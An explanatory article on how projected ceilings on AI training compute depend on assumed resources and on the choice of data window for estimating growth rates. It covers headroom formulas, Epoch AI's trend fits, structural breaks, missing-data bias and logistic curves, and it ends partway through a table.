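# How projected limits to AI scaling depend on the data window and on assumed resources

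## What a projected ceiling on AI scaling is made of

AI scaling means making AI models more capable by training them with more computation and more data. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year since 2010. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a report by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares that pace with the fastest years of mobile phone adoption (2x a year) and solar installation (1.5x a year). Training runs consume electricity and silicon, so they cannot keep growing this fast indefinitely, and forecasters try to estimate how large they can get and when their growth must slow. These estimates combine a growth rate, estimated from past data, with an assumed supply of power, chips, data, money and time. Both are uncertain, and changing either can change the result considerably.

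### Training compute and the case for more of it

A large language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its data well. The data come as tokens, which are short pieces of text or their equivalent in images and sound. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI uses a standard approximation:

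training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

One can also count from the hardware side:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × length of the run

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, illustrates both formulas. It has 405 billion parameters and took about 4e25 FLOP (4 followed by 25 zeros) to train, so by the first formula it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens. Meta ran 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. At about 1e15 operations a second each, those chips could have performed 1e26 FLOP in that time, so the run achieved roughly 40% of their peak speed. Any limit on training compute is a limit on a term in one of these formulas: too few chips, too little electricity to run them, too few tokens, or too little time before a newer method makes the model obsolete.

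Developers pay for larger runs because larger runs have produced better models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* illustrates this with GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation in GPQA scores across models of quite different design (R² = 0.45), and the correlation is stronger when one developer scales up a fixed recipe. The underlying pattern is a scaling law, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes as a power law, in which each doubling of an input brings the same fractional improvement.

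The fourfold growth comes mainly from more computation per dollar and more spending on hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts the improvement in computation per dollar at about 1.5x a year and the growth in hardware spending at about 2.5x, which multiply to 3.75x. Larger budgets have therefore contributed more to the growth than better chips, and budgets will keep growing only if people keep approving the increases.

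### Three quantities that people call a ceiling

A claim that scaling has "hit a wall" may be about the inputs or the returns on them. The strongest version is that the scaling laws themselves fail, but Epoch AI found scarce public evidence for that. A milder version is that the laws hold but scores on practical tasks fall short of expectations. Epoch AI judged the first models known to exceed GPT-4's scale, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, to be broadly on trend. Some people argue instead that developers will shift their effort from training to inference, the computation used to run a finished model. Epoch AI doubts this, since a better-trained model gets more out of the same amount of inference computation. It does accept that each further step in scaling is harder to supply, because it needs more money, power, chips and data at once.

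A ceiling is the largest scale that forecasters project to be reachable, either by a stated date or ever. They use the word for three quantities, which have different units and need different evidence.

The most literal kind of ceiling is the largest training run that supply will allow by a given year. To find it, a forecaster estimates how much of each resource will be available, converts each amount into the FLOP it would support, and takes the smallest result. Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 was about 2e29 FLOP, with power as the tightest of four constraints. The ceiling rises only with the supply of the scarcest resource, and only until another resource becomes the limit. If the supplies are uncertain, the smallest of the four actual outcomes will on average be lower than the smallest of the four average estimates, so a calculation that uses only the averages is too optimistic. Epoch AI's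 model draws the inputs jointly rather than one at a time. For instance, it assumes a rank correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data-centre power and growth in chip production, on the reasoning that large investments in one would go with large investments in the other.

Such a figure covers only technical feasibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind report, cautions that the supply analysis it relies on is evidence that a run is technically possible, not that a developer will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

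A forecaster may instead report a crossing date, the date at which an extrapolated trend reaches a ceiling. In the familiar case, the ceiling is the stock of public text written by people. Epoch AI estimates this stock at 1e14 to 1e15 tokens and the growth of language-model training sets at 2.7x a year. On that trend, a single training run could use the whole stock before 2030. The date marks only the point at which developers can no longer keep enlarging training sets with this text alone, which is a weaker claim than people usually take it to be. Epoch AI expects training to continue past that point, with developers turning to images, video and machine-generated data, and compute still growing.

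The remaining quantity is the maximum of a fitted S-curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon for leading models. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to these horizons and found that its inflection point, where the curve reaches half its maximum, fell in June 2025. The maximum is therefore twice the curve's height on that date. It doesn't depend on any estimate of power or chips, and it is measured in hours of work rather than FLOP. The three researchers wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and said they were not making a rigorous forecast of their own. Their data end in November 2025. METR's plot, which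 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces with points up to May 2026, still has an exponential shape.

Converting one of these quantities into another requires a further assumption. To turn a ceiling in FLOP into a crossing date, a forecaster needs to assume a growth rate. An S-curve approaches its maximum without ever reaching it, so a forecaster has to choose an arbitrary fraction of the maximum, such as 90%, to get a date.

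The examples also use two different methods. The curve-fitting approach projects from the shape of past data alone, as Ge and colleagues did when they derived a maximum from the bend in METR's series. The resource-based approach projects from estimates of how much of each input suppliers can deliver, as Epoch AI did when it converted gigawatts and chips into FLOP. The weakness of curve fitting is that a curve can match past data and still be the wrong one. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how test scores rise with further training, an S-shaped fit and a straight-line fit agree closely over the observed range but diverge beyond it. Resource estimates also contain fitted trends. Epoch AI's chip constraint assumes that production will grow by 30% to 100% a year, a range based partly on recent expansion, so the projection still depends on the choice of data.

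### From headroom to a date

Scaling charts nearly always use a log scale, on which equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP is as tall as the step from 1e28 to 1e29. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line and a fixed ceiling as a horizontal one, and they meet at the crossing date. This makes it hard to see how far a trend is below the ceiling in absolute terms. A trend that has climbed halfway up a gap of four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) has reached only 1% of the ceiling. A trend growing 4x a year is still at a quarter of the ceiling twelve months before the crossing.

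The steepness of the line has two common descriptions. The growth rate is the factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double. With the doubling time in months,

growth rate = 2^(12 / doubling time)

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A doubling every six months is therefore 4x a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses both forms in neighbouring sentences, though for slightly different things: 4x a year for developers' flagship models and six months for the average machine-learning model. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running overview, reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, which converts to 2.5x a year, and that the record for a single data centre doubles every seven months, or 3.3x a year. Mixing up the two forms is a common slip, and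 not a harmless one, because a doubling time of four months (8x a year) is a very different claim from growth of 4x a year.

Headroom is the ceiling divided by the present scale. If compute multiplies by the growth rate each year, then after t years it has multiplied by the growth rate to the power t, and it meets the ceiling when that factor equals the headroom. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the formula for a fixed ceiling:

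t = ln(headroom) / ln(growth rate)

At growth of 4x a year, headroom of 10,000 lasts 9.21 / 1.386, or 6.6 years. The table also includes a slower and a faster rate, with doubling times one month longer and one month shorter.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Years until headroom of 10,000 is gone | Extra years if the ceiling is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x a year | 7 months | 7.7 | 1.9 |
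| 4x a year | 6 months | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| 5.3x a year | 5 months | 5.5 | 1.4 |

The date when scaling reaches the ceiling depends on the ceiling's logarithm, so large errors in estimated supply shift the date only modestly. At 4x growth a year, underestimating the ceiling tenfold makes the projected date 1.7 years too early. Switching between the slowest and fastest growth rates in the table moves the date by 2.2 years, although their doubling times differ by only two months. Arguments about power supply tend to get more attention than arguments about the growth rate, though the growth rate arguably matters more for the date.

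Headroom also depends on the model and date from which it is measured. The figure of 10,000 is the ratio of Epoch AI's ceiling, 2e29 FLOP, to the compute used to train GPT-4, 2e25 FLOP. Epoch AI also notes that the largest training runs had reached about 5e25 FLOP when it wrote the analysis in 2024, which leaves headroom of 4,000. The two starting points give nearly the same end date. The headroom of 10,000 lasts 6.6 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023, until late 2029, and the headroom of 4,000 lasts 6.0 years from 2024, until 2030. Counting the headroom of 10,000 from late 2026 would wrongly give 2033, because that headroom is measured from GPT-4.

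The formula assumes a fixed ceiling, but many real ceilings rise. If supply also grows, the growth rate in the denominator is replaced by the ratio of the trend's growth rate to the supply's. Figures from *AI in 2030* show how much this can matter. Training compute for frontier models (roughly, the ten largest at the time of their release) grows 4x to 5x a year, and the installed stock of leading AI chips grows about 2.3x. One frontier run occupies about 2.5% of the stock while it lasts, so the headroom is about 40x. If the stock were fixed, compute growth of 4x a year would exhaust that headroom in 2.7 years. With the stock growing, it would take 6.7 years, or 4.8 years if compute grows 5x a year, provided that runs do not become longer.

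### Ceilings on inputs and ceilings on capability

Everything so far, apart from the S-curve, has concerned inputs. Readers of a compute forecast usually want to know what the resulting models will be able to do, but a limit on compute does not determine that.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues report that this requirement has fallen about threefold a year for image recognition, with one estimate for modern AI models closer to sixfold. They multiply the threefold figure by the growth in spending and in chip performance to get the growth of effective compute, a measure that counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. The product is 11.25x a year, which they round down to 10x. If physical training compute stopped growing at its ceiling while efficiency kept improving threefold a year,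 after two years a developer could train a model equivalent to one that would earlier have needed nine times the compute.

It is less certain whether efficiency would keep improving in that case. Epoch AI points to some evidence that researchers need growing compute to find better algorithms, so a ceiling on compute could also slow efficiency gains. Developers could still compensate with more inference. Epoch AI estimates that they can cut training compute tenfold and recover roughly the same capability with ten times as much inference, although nobody knows how far this tradeoff extends.

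Conversely, compute could keep growing fourfold a year while capability levelled off or rose only slowly. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by a constant factor, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress, whereas if capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They think it is impossible at present to say definitively which relationship holds. The choice of measure also matters, because a test score cannot exceed 100%, and a flat line near the top may reflect the test's limit rather than the model's. Sarma and colleagues caution against defining advanced AI by a threshold of training compute, because the amount of compute does not uniquely determine what a system can do.

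The two kinds of ceiling affect each other through money. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough with scale to justify the expense, as it has so far. If models stopped becoming more useful, investors could halt the growth of training runs long before power or chips did, and the largest run ever carried out would then be well below any ceiling calculated from supply.

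## Choosing the data window for the growth rate

Forecasters estimate the growth rate of training compute from past training runs, and they must choose a starting year, which models to include, and how to treat outliers. Even within a single database, different choices give growth rates from about 3x to nearly 10x a year. If training compute can grow 4,000-fold from its 2024 level, it reaches that ceiling in 6.9 years at 3.3x a year and in 3.7 years at 9.5x.

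### Fitting a line to past training runs

Constant growth looks like a straight line on a log scale, so the standard method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of each model's training compute:

log10(compute) = a + b × release date

With dates in years, the growth rate is 10^b, where b is the slope, so a slope of 0.6 means growth of about 4x a year. The usual fitting method, least squares, finds the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. Squaring the distances gives outliers a lot of influence, especially near the ends of the window, where a single model can tilt the line.

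Forecasters often estimate the uncertainty in a growth rate by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the original models, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others drop out. They refit the line to the new sample and repeat the procedure hundreds of times. The middle 90% of the resulting growth rates is the 90% interval. This interval reflects chance variation in which models are in the data, but not uncertainty about the choice of window or whether the trend is a straight line. The method also treats the models as independent. They aren't entirely, since a few developers train most of the largest ones, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

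A short window costs a lot of precision. If the release dates fall evenly across the window,

standard error of b = s × √12 / (window length × √number of models)

where s is the typical distance of a model from the line, in powers of ten. At a steady rate of releases, halving the window also halves the number of models, and the standard error becomes 2.8 times as large.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For models since February 2022, the estimate was 4.4x, but the interval was 1.5x to 11.8x, more than nine times as wide on a log scale. Epoch AI concluded that the trend had held. The recent data are consistent with that, but also with the growth rate having halved or doubled.

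### One database, many growth rates

The same study reports many versions of the estimate, so the effect of each choice is visible. Epoch AI used 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98 in its earlier paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). A model counts as notable if it comes from a paper with more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a well-known benchmark, has historical importance, or runs in a widely used product. Frontier models are again those that were among the ten largest when released.

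| Models | Window | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2x | 2.7x to 3.8x |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9x | 5.9x to 8.0x |
| Frontier, without two outliers | after a break near 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Frontier, with the two outliers | after a break near 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
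| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | after a break in mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Several of these intervals don't overlap, although all the estimates come from the same database. The interval of 5.9x to 8.0x around the 6.9x estimate appears to rule out 4.2x, which is the estimate from a later window. The choice of window and sample adds more uncertainty than the bootstrap measures.

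The highest figure in the table, 9.5x a year for language models, is high because it includes a period of catching up. In 2017 language models were small compared with the largest models in other fields, and they grew quickly as developers put more resources into them. They caught up with the overall frontier around mid-2020, near the launch of OpenAI's GPT-3, and have since faced the same limits on growth as other frontier models. Projecting the early growth forward would be a mistake, because it came from closing a gap that no longer exists. Epoch AI puts growth after the catch-up at about 5x a year and says the data would also allow up to 7x.

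Samples restricted to one company are even noisier. Growth was 5.3x a year for OpenAI's top models, with an interval of 2.5x to 10.2x, and 4.9x a year for Google DeepMind's. For OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, growth was 10.9x a year, but that series has only five models and its interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x.

The estimated growth rate of frontier compute depends little on how many of the largest models are included, but it does depend on the kind of rule used to select them. Epoch AI repeated its top-ten fit for the N largest models, with N from 5 to 20, and growth since 2010 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. In the 2022 paper, the researchers had instead counted a model as large-scale if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for a two-year period, on a log scale. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives 3.7x a year, compared with 5.3x for the top-ten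 rule. Epoch AI now prefers the top-ten rule because outliers and small models affect it less.

### Did growth slow around 2018?

The frontier grew 6.9x a year up to mid-2020 but only 5.3x a year over the full period, so growth must have been slower later on. Statisticians call a lasting change in a trend a structural break. The best-known test for one, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares a single line through all the data with two separate lines, one for each side of a chosen date:

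F = [(E − E1 − E2) / 2] / [(E1 + E2) / (n − 4)]

Here E is the sum of squared errors for the single line, E1 and E2 are the sums for the two separate lines, and n is the number of models. The 2 and the 4 appear because one line has two parameters and two lines have four. A large F means the separate lines fit better than the single line by more than chance would easily explain.

Chow's test assumes that the forecaster chose the break date before looking at the data. A forecaster who instead picks the most suspicious date from a chart will find breaks too often, because some date always looks suspicious in noisy data. In the 1990s, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding one or more breaks at unknown dates. It searches all possible dates, subject to a minimum number of observations in each segment, and requires stronger evidence of a break to account for the search.

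Epoch AI also searched for the date, allowing one break and requiring at least ten models on each side. It compared four shapes:

- a simple exponential, which is one straight line on a log scale
- a kinked exponential, whose slope changes at the break
- a discontinuous exponential, which can also jump to a new level at the break
- a hyperbola, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising

A more flexible shape always fits the existing data at least as well as a special case of it, so Epoch AI needed a way to penalise flexibility. It used the Bayesian information criterion:

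BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of models and L the likelihood of the data under the best fit. Lower is better, and people usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds 5.8 points. As a second check, Epoch AI used ten-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the models into ten groups, fitting the curve to nine of them and measuring its squared error on the tenth, for each group in turn.

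The results for frontier models depend on two systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other models of their time. DeepMind built them to play the board game Go, and most of their training compute went into simulating games.

| Shape | BIC compared with simple, AlphaGo included | Error | Recent growth | BIC compared with simple, AlphaGo excluded | Error | Recent growth |
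|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | 0.74 | 5.3x | 0 | 0.53 | 5.3x |
| Kinked | −37.9 | 0.63 | 3.3x | −20.9 | 0.51 | 4.2x |
| Discontinuous | −44.2 | 0.60 | 4.4x | −19.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x |
| Hyperbolic | +36.7 | 1.02 | n/a | +39.1 | 0.76 | n/a |

The hyperbola does badly in both samples, so there is no sign of steadily accelerating growth at the frontier. A break beats the simple exponential by a wide margin on BIC, with or without the AlphaGo systems, which is good evidence for a slowdown. Cross-validation, which tests predictions of models left out of the fit, is much less decisive. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink lowers the prediction error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the discontinuous fit is slightly worse than no break at all.

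The two AlphaGo systems lie just before the break and far above the line, so including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. In the kinked fit, this lowers the recent rate from 4.2x to 3.3x. The lower figure also depends on the shape of the fit. With the AlphaGo systems included, the discontinuous fit has the better BIC, and its recent growth rate is 4.4x. Epoch AI excluded the two systems as unusual examples of machine learning. That seems reasonable for a forecast about language models, but the result one expects can easily influence the decision to drop outliers, so it helps that the study reports both versions.

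For notable models as a whole, Epoch AI found no reliable break in the trend. The simple exponential has the best BIC. A chi-squared test gives p-values of about 0.01 for the kinked and discontinuous fits, which would normally count as significant, but an ordinary chi-squared test doesn't allow for the search over break dates. The supposed break is also unstable in the bootstrap, where its date ranges from 2013 to 2023 and the 90% interval for growth after it runs from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. Values so high can arise when the search places the break near the end of the data, leaving only a few models to determine the slope. Epoch AI still says it can't rule out an acceleration.

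Knowing why frontier growth slowed would help a forecaster choose a window, because the window should cover a period whose conditions still apply. Epoch AI suggests that before 2018 researchers ran experiments that were small compared with the hardware available, so they could scale up quickly once deep learning proved worthwhile. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but if it's right, the years before 2018 are a poor guide to the future, because developers can use up that spare hardware capacity only once.

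The starting year matters less, at least within a narrow range. In a later analysis of 63 frontier models, Epoch AI dropped models from before 2018 and again found growth of 4.2x a year, with an 80% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Starting in 2017 or 2019 gave very similar results.

### The 3.4-month doubling and what happened to it

The best-known estimate of compute growth used data that ended just before this slowdown. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, widely known as "AI and Compute", reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is growth of 11.5x a year, and a total increase of 300,000x from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, to AlphaGo Zero.

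OpenAI estimated each model's compute by counting operations where it could. Otherwise it worked from the hardware, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. It aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two or three. Compute rose so steeply that an error of this size has little effect on the growth rate. If AlphaGo Zero had used a third of the estimated compute, growth between the two endpoints would still have been 9.3x a year.

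The selection of models was probably a bigger problem. OpenAI looked at well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published information to estimate that compute. The window began when researchers started using graphics chips for neural networks and ended with a system that Epoch AI later excluded as an outlier. Much of the growth came from using more chips at once. Most results before 2014 used one to eight chips, while large runs between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100. Going from eight chips to a hundred is much easier than going from 100,000 to a million, which fits Epoch AI's explanation of the slowdown.

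OpenAI later added data back to 1959, which showed compute doubling about every two years until 2012. A single line fitted from 1959 to 2018 would have mixed growth of 1.4x a year with growth of 11.5x and described neither period, so a longer window isn't automatically safer. OpenAI also wrote that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term.

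In the 2022 report *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated when the largest training run would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States if the trend continued. The date was June 2026 if computing prices stayed the same, November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and May 2027 if it doubled every two years. They also calculated that if data centres received 35 million AI chips a year and kept each for three years, by December 2025 a single model would need every one of those chips for three full years. Ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year.

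The projected dates depend heavily on the growth rate and hardly at all on prices or chip supply. From the start of 2022, the trend would have taken about 4.4 years to reach GDP if prices stayed constant. At growth of 4.4x a year, the rate Epoch AI's 2022 paper found for 2010 to 2022, the same increase would have taken 7.3 years, until 2029. Using the longer data window therefore delays the date by almost three years, compared with eleven months for the most optimistic assumption about prices.

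Lohn and Musser used their projection of a training run the size of the US economy to argue that the trend had to break soon, and they saw signs that it already had. GPT-3 fell below the trend line, as did Nvidia's plan for a trillion-parameter model, which would have needed about 3.6e24 FLOP and been a year behind the line if it had appeared in October 2021. In 2023, Lohn analysed Epoch AI's data and found that frontier growth had slowed after about 2017.

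They were right that the growth rate of 2012 to 2018 could not last, but showing that a rate is unsustainable does not establish what rate will replace it. They also expected progress to come to rely far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. That prediction has been less accurate, because training compute kept growing 4x to 5x a year.

### What each window would have predicted

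One way to compare growth rates is to project training compute forward from an old model and see which rate best matches later models. Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, the largest model in mid-2020 at 3e23 FLOP, to the release dates of GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, using rates of 4x and 5x a year. The table adds the same calculation for three other rates.

| Growth rate and its source | Projection for GPT-4, March 2023 | Projection for Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
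|---|---|---|
| 3.2x, notable models up to June 2020 | 8e24 | 2e25 |
| 4x, Epoch AI's recent trend, low end | 1e25 | 4e25 |
| 5x, Epoch AI's recent trend, high end | 3e25 | 8e25 |
| 6.9x, frontier models up to June 2020 | 7e25 | 3e26 |
| 11.5x, OpenAI's trend for 2012 to 2018 | 3e26 | 2e27 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual compute | 2e25 | 5e25 |

Projecting training compute forward from GPT-3 at 4x to 5x a year fits later models well, but this is weaker support for the range than it appears, because Epoch AI derived it from data that include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A proper hindcast uses only data available when GPT-3 came out, which would have given annual growth rates of 3.2x for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. For Gemini Ultra, the lower rate gives about a third of the actual compute, and the higher rate gives about five times the actual amount. Epoch AI calls the resulting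 range much more uncertain but still reasonably consistent with what happened.

The frontier sample gave a worse forecast than the sample that included many smaller models, even though it more closely resembled the models forecasters wanted to predict. It still consisted largely of data from the fast growth before 2018, and two years of later data was not enough for anyone to be confident that the trend had broken. OpenAI's older window would have done far worse, overshooting GPT-4 by a factor of about 14 in less than three years.

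Actual compute growth from GPT-3 was 4.5x a year to GPT-4 and 4.3x a year to Gemini Ultra. This doesn't establish that 4x to 5x is the correct rate, because it covers only two models over three and a half years, and the compute figures for both are outside estimates.

### Growth of chip capacity and of the largest data centres

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only 2.5x a year. The two rates can differ for a while because developers can give a single training run a larger share of the world's chips and let it run for longer.

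The estimated growth rate for chips also depends on the window. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October, Epoch AI put growth since 2024 at about 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. Both figures are based on the chips sold in each quarter, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip), although Epoch AI described the 3.3x figure as growth in total capacity and the 2.5x figure as growth in new capacity. The gap between them is probably mostly due to the window, because only the fit from 2022 includes the surge of 2023, when H100 sales took off after the release of ChatGPT.

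Quarterly chip sales and the total stock of chips in use can grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI, the global stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed capacity was 2.7x that of 2024. If the stock stood at 100 units at the end of 2024, companies added 200 units in 2025 and 74 in 2024, so the stock grew 3.9x during 2024, from 26 units. If additions grow 2.5x in 2026, companies will add another 500 units and the stock will grow 2.7x, from 300 to 800. The stock's growth rate falls later than that of sales because the stock is still catching up with the surge in additions, so a forecaster who watches only the stock will notice a slowdown late.

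Growth is slower when measured over longer windows. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019. Growth over a single quarter is erratic, partly because chip makers release new generations every year or two, and sales pause before a new one and jump after it. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its TPU shipments, measured in computing power, between the second and third quarters of 2026. Four such quarters in a row would be growth of 16x a year. Growth in chip sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found the evidence statistically insignificant and thinks it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

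Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year, but this covers only the period since August 2024. The rate matches the chip figure since 2022 only by coincidence. The record depends on a handful of construction projects and reflects how much hardware companies are willing and able to put in one place, whereas chip sales cover the whole world. The largest data centre is also not necessarily the largest training cluster, since its owner may divide it between several jobs, and developers can link several sites for one run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) comes closer to measuring clusters and found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 2.5x a year.

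The single-site trend is based on ten observations. To test how much data errors might matter, Epoch AI randomly varied each site's capacity and opening date 1,000 times and refitted the line. The middle 90% of results ran from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. The choice of end date will soon matter as well. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, should remain the largest site until the second half of 2027, with much larger sites due shortly afterwards. Growth from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to Colossus 2 in September 2027 would be 2.6x a year. If Meta's Hyperion site reaches its planned 3.7 million four months later, ending the window there would raise the estimate to 3.1x a year, even though the underlying trend would not have changed.

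### Missing models at the recent end

The latest part of any window is the most relevant to a forecast but tends to have the worst data. Developers of closed models often publish too little to estimate training compute with either of the two formulas. Lohn and Musser had this problem with Megatron-Turing NLG, a large language model from 2021, whose developers described their hardware but didn't say how long the training took. Epoch AI likewise warned in its 2024 study that its database is missing many models, or compute estimates for them.

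If the models without estimates are the largest ones, smaller models take their places in the top ten, and the frontier appears to slow down. Random gaps would do little harm. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. With growth of 5x a year, the largest run a year later should have been about 2.5e27 FLOP. Either frontier training stalled or somebody trained a larger model without disclosing enough to estimate it. An undisclosed model seems more likely to me, but as only part of the explanation. OpenAI's total computing power had been growing around 4x a year, which makes a complete stall hard to believe, but some of that capacity went to serving users, so training compute may have grown more slowly.

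Suppose true growth is 4x a year, but the recorded frontier for the last two years is too low by a factor of four because the largest models are missing. A line fitted to 14 years of data then gives growth of 3.7x a year, while eight years of data give 3.3x and four years give only 2.4x. The years with missing models make up more of a shorter window, so a forecaster who shortens the window to pick up recent changes also picks up more of this bias.

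Selection and missing data can also distort growth estimates. Papers take time to reach the 1,000 citations that can qualify a model for Epoch AI's database, so recent models enter mainly by setting records or being widely used. These criteria may favour large models, which would make growth among notable models look too fast. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI separately estimated annual growth in chip speed (1.41x), the number of chips (1.69x) and training time (1.53x). These multiply to 3.6x, but compute itself grew 4.2x a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to values that are missing for different models in each series.

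Hardware series also have unreliable endpoints. Epoch AI marks its chip sales for the last quarter of 2025 as incomplete because Nvidia's financial quarter ended in October. The figure for Nvidia's B300 chip in that quarter is only a third of the previous quarter's, so a trend line that included it would falsely suggest that sales had collapsed.

The simplest remedy is to end the window before the gaps in the data become serious, but this leaves out the newest models. Another is to give each undisclosed model a range of plausible values, based on its developer's hardware and spending, and refit the line many times with values drawn from those ranges. This widens the interval for the growth rate but keeps those models in the fit.

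### Combining long and short windows

Choosing a data window involves a tradeoff between bias and variance. A long window gives a precise estimate of a growth rate that may be out of date, while a short one gives a noisy estimate of the current rate. The same tradeoff arises for other AI trends, including time horizons.

Even after a clear break in a trend, including some data from before the break can improve a forecast, as Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007. The older data bias the estimate but also make it less noisy, which can reduce the total forecast error. They help most when the break was small or when few observations have accumulated since. After a large break with plenty of later data, they mostly make the forecast worse. OpenAI's break in 2012, from a doubling time of two years to one of 3.4 months, was clearly large. It is much less clear whether the frontier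 slowdown near 2018, from a full-period rate of 5.3x to a recent rate of 4.2x, was large enough to justify dropping the earlier data.

Forecasters rarely know the size or date of a break well enough to calculate the best window. Pesaran and Andreas Pick therefore studied a simpler approach in 2011. They made the same forecast from many windows of different lengths and averaged the results. They found that the average usually had a smaller error than a forecast from any single window, except when breaks were very small. For an exponential trend, one can average the logarithms of the growth rates. Epoch AI's two frontier estimates, 5.3x a year since 2010 and 4.2x since about 2018, average to 4.7x this way. A fuller version would use every starting year from 2010 to perhaps 2021.

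Averaging growth rates across windows protects against a badly chosen starting year, but all the windows end at the same date and so share the same recent data. In the example with missing models, where true growth was 4x a year, the rates from the 14-, 8- and 4-year windows average 3.1x. No combination of starting years would recover the true rate, because every window includes the two years in which the largest models are missing.

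## Fitting a curve that levels off

A straight line on a log scale never levels off, whatever data window it is fitted to. To get a ceiling from past data alone, a forecaster has to fit a curve that has a maximum, and most use the logistic curve. But logistic curves with very different maxima look almost identical in their early years.

### Why early data cannot fix the maximum

The formula for a logistic curve is

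y(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

where K is the maximum, t0 is the date of the inflection point and r is the early growth rate in natural-log units (1.386 for growth of 4x a year). Well before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters:

y(t) ≈ K × exp(−r × t0) × exp(r × t)

This is ordinary exponential growth. Early data can determine its rate, r, and its level, K × exp(−r × t0), but not K and t0 separately. Doubling K and moving t0 later by one doubling time leaves the level unchanged.

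Suppose a quantity at first grows 4x a year, about the recent pace of training compute, and then levels off. A second curve has a maximum ten times higher and an inflection point 1.66 years later (ln 10 / ln 4). The table shows the gap between the two curves over time.

| Lower curve, as a share of its maximum | Time from its inflection point | How far the other curve is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 years before | 5% |
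| 10% | 1.6 years before | 10% |
| 20% | 1 year before | 22% |
| 50% | at the inflection point | 82% |
| 80% | 1 year after | 257% |

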